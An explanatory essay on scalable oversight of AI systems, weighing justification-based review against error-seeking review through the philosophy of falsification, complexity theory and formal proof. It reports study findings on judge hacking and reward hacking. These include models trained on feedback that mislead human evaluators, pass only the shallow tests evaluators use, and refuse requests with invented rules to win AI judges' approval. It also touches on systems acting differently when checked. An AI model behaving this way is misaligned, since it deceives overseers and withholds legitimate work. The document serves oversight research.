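# Error Detection versus Justification in the Oversight of AI Systems

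## The problem of checking work beyond the checker's competence

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot easily check. Developers rely on verdicts about AI models' outputs to train the models and to decide which outputs to use and which systems to release. These verdicts are only useful if the overseer, the person or AI model that decides whether another system's output is acceptable, can tell good work from bad. This gets harder as the work gets longer and more specialised.

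*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats the problem mainly as a shortage of time for evaluation. In its example, an office-cleaning robot would ideally be rewarded according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has those hours for every training example, so the designers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes ability instead, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

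In practice the two versions of the problem overlap. Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that in the central case, people could understand any particular action of an AI system given enough time, but the system takes far too many actions for anyone to spend that long on each. A fault too subtle to find in the time available is in effect beyond the overseer's understanding. Code is the usual example. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the possibility that models will write millions of lines that people cannot parse. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that people can still read and understand what models produce, and that many current methods will no longer work in the same way once they cannot.

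### How verdicts shape a model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularised the standard form of training from human feedback. A person looks at two samples of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each sample a score r, and training fits the scores to the rule

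P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

A two-point lead for A corresponds to an 88% chance that the person prefers A. The system then trains against the reward model, which can score far more attempts than people can.

The reward model learns what people approve of, so if they approve of the wrong sample, the procedure has no independent way to detect the mistake. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption describes lapses in attention reasonably well, but it poorly describes a rater who picks the worse sample every time because its flaw takes expertise to see.

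Training from AI feedback uses a language model, rather than people, to compare answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a version developed to make a chatbot less harmful. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then trains on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers against a principle, and a reward model learns from those comparisons and is used to train the chatbot further. These comparisons cost less than human ones, but the paper notes that their quality depends on the supervisor keeping pace with the ability of the system it supervises and staying aligned with the intended goals. For mathematics and code, developers often use a program instead, which compares an answer with a key or runs the code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) documents mistakes that such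 programs make.

Every one of these arrangements is open to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is measured. The cleaning robot, if rewarded for seeing no mess, could disable its own vision. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case in which human raters judged a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where the raters could not tell whether it had grasped the object.

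The robotic hand is a simple instance of judge hacking, in which a model learns to convince the judge without being right. This requires no intention to deceive. Training reinforces whatever wins approval, and these raters could not tell a real grasp from an apparent one. The errors that remain in the finished system are therefore not a representative sample of errors in general. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that in AI-written research, optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

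### Two reviews of one patch

Suppose an AI system submits a patch, a proposed 2,000-line change to the software that charges an online shop's customers. The software sometimes charges a customer twice when a connection drops and the browser tries again. The patch comes with an explanation: each payment now carries a unique number, which the server records before charging the card, and the server ignores any later request with the same number.

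One reviewer reads the system's explanation of the patch. The design is familiar, the steps follow from each other, and the three functions the reviewer opens match the description, so the reviewer approves the patch. This is justification-based oversight, which means accepting an output because the reasons offered for it look sound. The reviewer knows that a sensible account of the patch exists and that a small part of the code agrees with it, but has only the system's explanation to rely on for the remaining lines.

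An AI system's account of its own work is usually accurate, though not always. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found that 406 of 23,247 changes submitted by coding agents had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. The most common problem was a description of changes the agent had not made. Even so, a reviewer may have good reason to want an explanation. Programmers' comments collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) include the complaint that AI-written code arrives without a design rationale, so the reviewer has to work out what it was for before judging whether it is correct. An explanation supplies that purpose, but it also lets the system under review set the standard by which its work is judged.

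A second reviewer puts the explanation aside and tries to make the patch fail. The reviewer drops connections halfway, repeats requests, sends malformed numbers, and finally sends one payment to two servers at the same time. Both servers look up the number, neither finds it, and both charge the card. This is error-seeking oversight, in which the checker searches an output or a system for faults and accepts it only if they find none. The reviewer now knows the patch is wrong and can demonstrate it to anyone, without having judged most of the 2,000 lines.

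If the patch had survived, the reviewer would know much less, only that a certain set of attacks did not break it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This was a slight exaggeration. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra's own essay allows for functions with so few possible inputs that a tester can try them all. Payment software has too many possible inputs for that.

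The second reviewer also needs a standard for what counts as failure. This need is easy to miss here because everyone agrees that a double charge is wrong. If the output were a plan for a research programme, it would be much less clear what failure the reviewer should try to provoke.

### What the overseer receives

A capability gap is a difference in ability between an overseen system and its overseer. An overseer facing such a gap will usually want help from other AI systems or automated tools. Oversight methods differ in what this help provides, and so in how much work the overseer still has to do.

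| The overseer receives | Methods | What the overseer must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | One-sided explanation; reading written reasoning as an argument | Are the reasons true, and do they cover the whole output? |
| Objections | Critics; the attacking side of a debate | Is the alleged fault real? |
| Failing cases | Software tests; red teaming; audits | Does this count as a failure, and how serious is it? |
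| Alarms | Consistency checks; anomaly detection; monitors of written reasoning | Has anything gone wrong at all? |

In one-sided explanation, also called consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. A critic is a system used to find errors in the answer of another system, the proposer. Red teaming means deliberately provoking bad behaviour. Consistency checks compare a system's answers to related questions, and anomaly detection flags activity that departs from the usual pattern.

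Two methods fit more than one row. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and each can both defend its own answer and attack the other's. A chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, can be read as a justification or checked for misbehaviour. Reading it as a justification requires it to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, while checking it for misbehaviour only requires that the misbehaviour leave some trace in the text.

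How much scalable oversight is in everyday use depends on how broadly the term is defined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that an AI reviewer checks every proposed code change within OpenAI. That reviewer is a critic in the sense above, though it may not count as a scalable oversight protocol.

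### Judging an output and judging a system

The same evidence can weigh differently in deciding whether to accept this patch and in deciding whether to let the same system write patches all year with only light review. The double charge is enough reason to reject the patch. It also proves that the system makes such mistakes, but not how often, and a company might sensibly keep a system that produces one bad patch in five hundred.

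A clean test record is evidence of how a system will behave in future only if the tests resemble later use and the system behaves the same way when it recognises a test. Leike describes automated auditing, a current method in which an AI agent puts the target model into difficult scenarios to try to draw out misbehaviour, and another model grades what happens. Developers can also argue for a system as a whole with a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough for a particular use. *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which looks at the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which tries to understand how the system producing it will generalise.

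### Four possible verdicts

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 patches, of which 80 are correct and 20 faulty.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patch (80) | 72 correct acceptances | 8 false alarms |
| Faulty patch (20) | 6 false acceptances | 14 correct rejections |

The overseer is right 86 times out of 100. That sounds respectable until one notices that approving everything would have scored 80. Recall, the share of real errors that the search finds, is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Of the 78 patches that pass, about one in 13 is faulty. (The common term "false positive" is treacherous here. For someone grading answers it means a wrong answer that passed, while for someone running an alarm it means an alarm about nothing.)

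In training, false acceptances generally do the most harm, but the damage is limited if the overseer's errors are random. For example, if a faulty patch earns the reward 30% of the time and a correct one 90% of the time, correct work still has an advantage of 0.6. Gupta and Joshi express this advantage generally as J = 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false alarm rate). As long as J is positive, training tends to push in the right direction, but more slowly.

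Real overseers' errors follow patterns, which changes the arithmetic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on the output's content, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. Suppose all six faulty patches got through because they included an impressive set of tests that never touched the faulty code. A system that happens to produce such tests earns the full reward each time. Training therefore makes the trick more frequent, and the false acceptance rate climbs from 30% towards 100% even though the overseer has not changed. Systematic false alarms, by contrast, tend to correct themselves, because a system whose good patches are rejected for an unusual layout can switch to another layout and go on writing good patches. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger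 Models*, describe the same asymmetry, in which false acceptances teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false alarms only withhold reward from good answers.

This tendency has exceptions. Training reinforces a flaw only if the model can find it and produces it often enough. An overseer that rejects everything also gives the model nothing to learn from. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explicitly declines to conclude from its results that false acceptances are intrinsically worse than false rejections. After training, the priorities can reverse. Trębacz and colleagues accept oversensitive checks during training, but they tuned their deployed reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss some bugs, because programmers stop using a tool that bothers them too often.

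### Testing oversight with a weaker judge

Counting the four verdicts requires ground truth, the independently known correct answer, which an overseer of a more capable system lacks. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger identifies this lack as the reason such oversight is hard. Researchers get around the problem by making the judge weak on purpose.

Bowman and colleagues describe a design called sandwiching, first proposed by Ajeya Cotra. The experimenter picks a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. In Cotra's illustration, people without medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model, with no help from clinicians or medical texts. They work with the model until they are satisfied, and experts then grade the result. A simpler variant replaces the experts with questions whose answers the experimenter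 already knows. Many studies also replace the human participants with a small AI model, which judges the answers of a larger one.

The experimenter chooses how often the proposer is wrong, and this affects what counts as a good score. In some designs, experimenters instruct the proposer to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers to it scores 50%. If the proposer instead defends the answer it believes, and is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores 75%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) argues that an oversight method should have to beat simple deference.

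The design can measure how a method performs as the judge falls further behind the proposer, but only on tasks that some human or program can still grade. But Bowman and colleagues want a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models, when no expert is available to grade the result.

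## Why one fault can be easier to verify than a whole justification

The reviewer who sent one payment to two servers could reject a 2,000-line patch after reading very little of it. The philosopher of science Karl Popper explained this imbalance between proving and disproving in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. He traced it to the logical form of universal statements, which are claims about every member of a class. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. "This software never charges a customer twice" is a universal statement about every possible sequence of requests, so one double charge disproves it.

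The underlying inference is modus tollens. If a theory implies an observation and the observation fails to appear, the theory is false. A successful prediction doesn't prove a theory true, because false theories also make some true predictions. Popper called theories that pass their tests "corroborated", meaning that nobody has yet found a reason to discard them, and he denied that passing makes them even probable. His logic therefore helps an overseer much more with rejecting outputs than with accepting them. Accepting an output requires a separate statistical argument about how likely the search was to find a fault.

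Popper also valued claims that are easy to refute. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" cannot be refuted because it rules nothing out. A patch description that promises "more robust payments" has the same problem. If developers reward an AI system for surviving criticism, it can earn the reward by being vague, so an overseer looking for errors has to insist on claims specific enough to be refuted.

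### Justification as a standard of rationality

William Bartley, a student of Popper's, extended the idea beyond science in *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962). He argued against the doctrine that a rational person accepts only what argument or experience justifies. Anyone can ask for the reason behind a reason, so the doctrine leads to an endless regress, a circle, or a starting point that one simply adopts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* also summarises Bartley's argument that the theory that rationality consists in proof fails its own standard because it has no proof, while the theory that rationality consists in openness to criticism can itself stay open to criticism. Watkins (1969), in *Comprehensively Critical Rationalism*, condenses Bartley's definition of a rationalist to someone who holds every belief open to criticism, including basic standards, and never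 cuts an argument short by appealing to faith.

Hauptli (1991), in *A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism*, challenges Bartley's claim that every position can stay open to criticism. If someone successfully criticized the critical method itself, its followers would have to give it up, along with their commitment to re-examining that criticism. The criticism would then be final, so not everything would have stayed open. This is a real problem for Bartley's comprehensive claim, but an overseer needs only that criticism can sometimes settle a question when there are no further reasons to give.

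The need to support each reason with another is also a practical problem. A reviewer who asks why a design is safe gets a reason, asks what supports it, and continues until the answer is something the reviewer already knows. If the system knows far more than the reviewer, that may never happen, and the reviewer will stop at a statement that only sounds right.

David Miller's *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (2007) proposes replacing "the insoluble problem of what our theories are based on" with the soluble problem of exposing their shortcomings. Miller argues that a justification for a claim almost always assumes the claim somewhere, and this circularity means it establishes nothing. An argument against a claim can safely assume it, because the aim is to derive a contradiction from it. Miller's *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice* (2007) mentions the law that heated metals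 expand in proportion to the rise in temperature. Because a mercury thermometer relies on the expansion of a metal, readings that agree with the law count for little, but readings that conflict with it still show that something is wrong.

An overseer can use a proposer's statements as evidence against the proposer even without trusting them. Suppose the proposer writes, in explaining a patch, that the server records every payment number before charging the card. If the server's log contains a charge with no recorded number, either the explanation or the log is wrong, and the reviewer has found a problem even without knowing which.

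Miller's stronger claim, that positive reasons have no role in rationality, is harder to accept. In *Non-justificationism and the negativist legend about Karl Popper's philosophy*, Sepetyi argues that rationality essentially involves weighing reasons, and that Popper thought so too. Miller concedes that critical rationalism has no well-developed account of practical decisions. He imagines two thoroughly tested headache cures: aspirin, which works 99% of the time, and macaroons, which work 2% of the time. He struggles to explain on his own principles why anyone should prefer the aspirin, tries an answer based on the price of insurance, and asks his audience to tell him what is wrong with it. An overseer choosing between two AI systems with different error rates faces the same problem, and ignoring the better record would be perverse.

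### A failed test does not locate the mistake

The best-known objection to Popper is older than his book. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. Newton's theory that light consists of fast-moving particles, together with several other assumptions, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light is slower in water. In Duhem's view, this proved that the system contained at least one error, which might be in the particle hypothesis or in the assumptions about how matter acts on the particles. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the location of an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel.

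In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. He argued that one can hold on to any statement by adjusting others, if necessary by pleading hallucination or revising the laws of logic. The combined objection is usually called the Duhem-Quine thesis.

The double charge rules out a correct patch only if the test program really sent the same payment number twice and the simulated bank recorded each charge once. Someone defending the patch could blame either one.

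Popper admitted that such escapes are always logically possible, so he proposed that scientists should refuse to add an assumption just to rescue a theory. Buchholz and Raidl (2022) explain in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* that Imre Lakatos later refined this rule. Lakatos allowed a rescuing assumption if it made the theory more informative about the world, but not if it merely reinterpreted the result that contradicted it. Suppose the defender replies that a device in front of the servers always routes repeated requests to the same machine. This reply is fair because the reviewer can now test the device, whereas replying only that the test was unrealistic would give the reviewer nothing more to check.

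Popper (1976), in *Background knowledge and scientific growth*, adds that criticism always starts from some shared assumptions, but that critics can challenge these one at a time. Miller recommends choosing auxiliary assumptions for a test that are unadventurous and, for now, uncontroversial.

These replies have a drawback. Buchholz and Raidl note that Lakatos's version replaces logical disproof with a rejection on which the relevant scientists agree. This matters less for oversight, since an overseer has to make a decision anyway. Miller's advice is the most useful part because it explains that a reported fault is easy to verify when the test behind it relies only on things the overseer already trusts. A software reviewer can often work like the watchmaker, by running the same test on the old code or swapping out the simulated bank. But if a critic objects that a proof misapplies a theorem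 from a field the overseer has never studied, the objection may be as hard to judge as the proof.

### The cost of finding a fault and the cost of confirming it

Suppose an answer rests on an argument of 1,000 steps, and an overseer needs a minute to check each one. Because a single bad step is enough to break the argument, the overseer needs almost 17 hours to confirm that it is sound, but only a minute to confirm that a particular step, such as step 412, is false.

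Small doubts about each step add up when an overseer has to verify a whole argument, but rejecting the argument can require confidence about only one step. An overseer who is 99.9% sure of each step in a 1,000-step argument, and whose possible mistakes are independent, should be only about 37% sure of the whole argument, since 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37. If the overseer is instead 99.9% sure that step 412 is false, they should be at least that sure that the argument fails.

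All this assumes that somebody has pointed to step 412. Otherwise, an overseer who reads the steps in random order will read about 500 on average before reaching the faulty one. With time for only 50 steps, the chance of reaching it is 5%. Rejecting a faulty argument therefore requires both finding the fault and confirming it. A capable critic can do the search, however much work it takes, so that the overseer only has to confirm the fault. If the critic finds no fault, the overseer can't tell from that alone whether the argument is sound or its fault was too hard to find.

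A fault can also be easy to suggest but hard to confirm. For example, anyone can suggest that a correlation between diet and illness comes from some unmeasured difference between the groups, but finding out whether it does may take a new study. A critic that produces many objections of this sort gives the overseer more work than it saves.

Not every faulty argument has a single step that is wrong. An argument might use "payment" to mean a customer's request in step 12 and a completed charge in step 700, and each step might be acceptable given the meaning it uses. Researchers studying debate between AI systems have encountered obfuscated arguments, in which even an expert who knows that something is wrong cannot locate the flaw.

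A pointer to a supposed fault can also mislead the overseer. Suppose the overseer wrongly judges 1% of sound steps to be false. In a sound 1,000-step argument, it would then accept a mistaken objection to about ten steps. A critic trained to win the overseer's agreement can learn to pick those ten, which is judge hacking, and the overseer's error rate on the steps it sees will be far above 1%. Checking one step still takes little effort, but the result is much less reliable than if the step had been chosen at random.

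Finding a fault in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Antoni Diller (2015), in *Pancritical rationalism*, accuses Bartley of rejecting conclusions because the arguments for them fail. A true conclusion can follow from false premises, so refuting the foundations of a theory doesn't refute the theory. In the same way, a false sentence in the patch's description refutes only the description, whereas the double charge refutes the patch itself. If the description was the overseer's only reason to accept the patch, the overseer again doesn't know whether the patch works. An overseer who rejected every output that came with a flawed argument would raise false alarms about correct work.

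### Claims for which the justification is shorter

The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "unicorns exist". Finding one unicorn would prove this claim, but no number of unsuccessful searches would refute it.

In arithmetic, the equation 91 = 7 × 13 proves that 91 is composite, meaning that it is the product of smaller whole numbers. Anyone can check this in seconds without knowing how the factors were found. The obvious way to show that 97 is not composite is to try possible factors and find that none of them divides it. Trying 2, 3, 5 and 7 is enough for 97, but the same search would take far too long for a number with hundreds of digits.

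Computer scientists use the word certificate for evidence that is short and quick to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has a certificate. One example is whether a university can fit its exams into ten time slots without any student having two at once. If it can, a timetable proves it, and a clerk can check the timetable line by line. coNP is the class for which every correct "no" has a certificate. One example is whether a given program, known to run quickly, sorts every list of up to 100 numbers correctly. If it doesn't, one list that it sorts incorrectly proves it. "Short" here means that the certificate's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The definitions don't limit how long it takes to find a certificate.

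Complexity theorists have long expected NP and coNP to be different classes. If they are right, some questions have short evidence for only one of their answers, and there is no general way to give a short proof that the exams will not fit. But a short certificate can exist even when none is obvious. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime number has a short certificate proving it is prime, and in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast way to test whether a number is prime without a certificate.

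Whether an overseer should ask for reasons or look for faults depends partly on the claim. If an AI system reports that it can break a cipher, the overseer should ask it to decrypt a message. The overseer should test a claim that nobody can break the cipher by setting other systems to attack it. Many claims combine the two forms, so that one example can't prove them and one fault can't easily refute them. "This is the best treatment for the patient" is a claim about all the alternatives, but anyone who objects that another treatment is better has to justify that objection, and others may then object to the justification. Complexity results about debate rely on this alternation between justification and objection.

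### Checking an output without trusting the program

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan addressed the problem of untrusted software in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker receives an input and a program's output, and may also run the program on other inputs. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker should accept the output. If the output is wrong, the checker should reject it with high probability, whatever the program does on other inputs. The checker must also do substantially less work of its own than solving the problem would take. Otherwise it could just compute the answer again, perhaps with the same bug.

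An older method by Rūsiņš Freivalds shows how much less work it can take to check an answer than to compute it. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with 1,000 rows each takes about a billion multiplications by the schoolbook method. To check a claimed product, the checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second table and then by the first, and compares the result with the claimed product times the same column. This takes about three million multiplications. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is less than one in a million.

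Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism tests a program that decides whether two networks are identical except for the labels on their points. If the program answers "yes", the checker can use further questions to extract a matching of the labels and verify it. A "no" has no obvious certificate, so the checker secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks do differ, a correct program will always answer this correctly. But if they are identical except for their labels, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one was picked, and the program can only guess. After twenty rounds, a wrong "no" again has about a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected.

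This puts an overseer in an unusually good position, because the checker can accept or reject a verdict it could not have reached alone, with a known error rate and without using the program's explanation. But the method depends on exact mathematical structure, which has to be found separately for each problem. Blum and Kannan's model also treats the program as a fixed source of answers, which fits buggy software better than an AI system that may recognise that it is being checked and respond differently.

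### Machine-checked proof

Formal proof is the main case in which checking a whole justification scales. The author writes every step in a formal language, and a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle uses a small program called the kernel to check that each step follows by fixed rules. This check doesn't require understanding the argument, and later steps are no harder to check than earlier ones. Unless the kernel has a bug, it rejects invalid steps even when the system that produced the proof is far more capable than its overseer or is trying to deceive.

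The proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, shows how computer checking differs from human review. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined long written arguments with large computer calculations. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write the whole proof in a formal language that a computer could check. This largely removes the difficulty of verifying a long proof, because a computer can check every step with little human effort.

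A checked proof doesn't establish that the formal statement is the one people wanted. Suppose an AI system proves that the patched software never charges the same payment number twice. Software that charges nobody also satisfies this statement. Requiring that every valid payment be charged once rules out that useless solution, but the proof may still be about a mathematical model with only one server, while the fault in the patch appears only with two. Someone who understands the shop has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. These are usually much shorter than the proof, which saves the overseer a lot of work, but judging them requires a kind of understanding that the kernel doesn't need. Looking for faults helps here too, because a good way to test a specification is to try to write a worthless program that meets it.

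Most work has no such checker. No formal language captures whether a summary is fair or a research plan is promising. In medicine and the other empirical sciences, a valid derivation can start from a false assumption about the world that only observation will reveal.

### Falsification-first standards for AI-assisted science

Fa and Culjak (2026) contrast software with empirical science in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. When a coding agent's program fails a test, the agent tries again, so repeated attempts narrow the set of possible programs. An agent analysing a fixed dataset, however, can keep changing the statistical model, and each change adds another plausible explanation.

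They demonstrated this by giving two agents the same American health survey data. They prompted one agent to find evidence that higher vitamin D goes with less depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to make defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for. The first found that each additional 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower, a tiny but statistically significant difference. The second reported no evidence of an association, with an estimate close to zero. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% confidence interval, converted to the same units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. Still, someone who read only one of the reports would come away with the conclusion its agent had been prompted to reach.

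Fa and Culjak propose that no such result should count as complete without the best available attempt to refute it. Journals would require a runnable copy of the analysis, and reviewers would use agents to try to break its main claim. Scientists have long known they should do this, but it used to take a lot of work. If agents make analyses much easier to produce, they also make refutations much easier to attempt. Fa and Culjak say less about how a reviewer should weigh the hundreds of objections an agent could raise.

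*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a system along these lines, called POPPER. One AI agent designs a statistical test of some consequence of a hypothesis, and a second carries it out. The system converts each test's p-value, p, into a measure of evidence called an e-value, using the formula e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the e-values together and stops when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated false-positive rate. At α = 5%, the threshold is 20. One example tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein involved in immune responses. The product was 0.5 after the first test, which found nothing, then 2.67 after the second and 30.78 after the fourth. In a study with nine biostatisticians and computational biologists, POPPER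 matched the experts' performance in about a tenth of the time.

POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, here that ZAP70 does *not* regulate interleukin-2, and when it succeeds it declares the original hypothesis validated. Popper would not have called this falsification of the hypothesis, since it uses the search for faults to produce a positive justification. Its error guarantee also depends on an auxiliary assumption of the kind Duhem described, that whenever the null hypothesis is true, every smaller null hypothesis the agent tests is true as well. Language models judge whether this holds, with another model checking for relevance. Fa and Culjak cite a false positive from POPPER's own records, in which it treated a genetic association in one type of white blood cell as evidence of regulation. They argue that agents should also design new experiments to separate the competing explanations,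 since reanalysing stored data often cannot.

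## Explanations from the system being judged

The easiest way to check an answer is often to ask the system that gave it for its reasons. This is called open consultancy, in which the system defends the answer it chose rather than one an experimenter assigned. Recchia and colleagues note that Fabien Roger, who coined the term, also included a training step, in which the system's reward is the judge's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. This reward is easy to set up because nobody needs to know the correct answer, but for the same reason it reinforces convincing explanations whether or not they are true.

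### How rewarding approval selects for persuasiveness

Training on a judge's approval makes an answer more common the higher the judge scores it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from a standard formula for the ideal outcome of such training:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(βr) / Z.

Here r is the answer's score, β measures how strongly training favours high scores, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, but the result applies to any trait of an answer, including being wrong.

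Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 60% of the time. The judge can't check the answer, and gives 2 points for a polished explanation and 0 for a plain one.

| Answer | Before training | After training (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Correct, polished | 10.0% | 32.4% |
| Wrong, plain | 30.0% | 13.2% |
| Wrong, polished | 10.0% | 32.4% |

The average score more than triples, from 0.4 to 1.3, while accuracy falls from 60% to 54%. Accuracy falls because a quarter of the wrong answers were polished to begin with, compared with a sixth of the correct ones, even though the judge has no preference for wrong answers. If polish had been equally common in both groups, accuracy would have stayed at 60%, and if it had been more common among correct answers, accuracy would have risen. In general, a trait becomes more common when the average of e^(βr) is higher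 among answers that have it than among answers that don't.

As β grows, a few extreme scores can dominate that average. Suppose a better judge gives correct answers 1 point and nearly all wrong answers 0, but one answer in 1,000 is wrong and comes with an explanation so convincing that it scores 5. Training at β = 1 raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, but at β = 2 accuracy drops to 17% because these convincing wrong answers make up 82% of the output. An overseer who sees only the scores would see them improve throughout. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, though a model that is almost always right has few errors to amplify.

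The same selection can happen without training. If a user generates many answers and keeps the one with the most convincing explanation, the traits of the most convincing answers become more common.

To remedy sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. The penalty is feasible because agreement with the user is visible in the text. An overseer who can't recognise wrong answers has no similarly visible feature to penalise.

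### What training against a judge has produced

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in people. A small language model was trained to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using two different reward models. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Training raised approval by 6 percentage points with the first reward model and 9 with the second, but barely changed correctness. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the first and from 47% to 70% with the second. The trained model contradicted itself less and fabricated more plausible evidence.

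In a second experiment, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program a model had written, and they could write and run their own tests. A pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After this training, the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 30% to 48%. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test a student wrote, but now some passed all three to five of a student's tests. The problem therefore extends beyond explanations. When people search for faults, as these students did, training can select for whatever faults a shallow search misses.

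In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the story experiment. The code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the stories. The system therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward could only track how good an argument sounded. When the researchers switched to a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full story, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

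Their correction greatly weakens the original paper as evidence about ordinary training. It is less informative about training across a wide capability gap, where the system can work out the right answer but the judge can't check it. In the original experiment neither the system nor the reward model had the story, and in the corrected one both did. Nobody tested a system that had read the story with a judge that had not.

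Other experiments have found that approval and quality diverge. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), feedback training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether AI judges are harder to fool when they reason before giving a verdict. They used a large model as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller judges, some with reasoning and some without, to imitate its scores. They then trained other models to score well with each small judge. Models trained against the non-reasoning judges eventually earned almost perfect scores from those judges, but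 their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges scored well with both those judges and the gold-standard judge.

The researchers read the outputs of the models that had scored well with both judges and found that one had learned to refuse requests, justify the refusals with invented rules, and praise its own response. These false justifications also worked on a different judge in a public benchmark, where this small model beat a much stronger model in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. The trick still worked on the gold-standard judge after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it. On a fixed set of outputs, the two kinds of small judge had agreed with the gold standard about equally well. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy once a model trains against it. A stronger judge in the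 final evaluation may also miss the problem if it accepts the same bad reasons.

### How people respond to explanations

Recchia and colleagues studied people judging a model that had not been trained to persuade them. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they gave an answer, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time, and the researchers picked the questions so that its initial answer was right on exactly three of the four.

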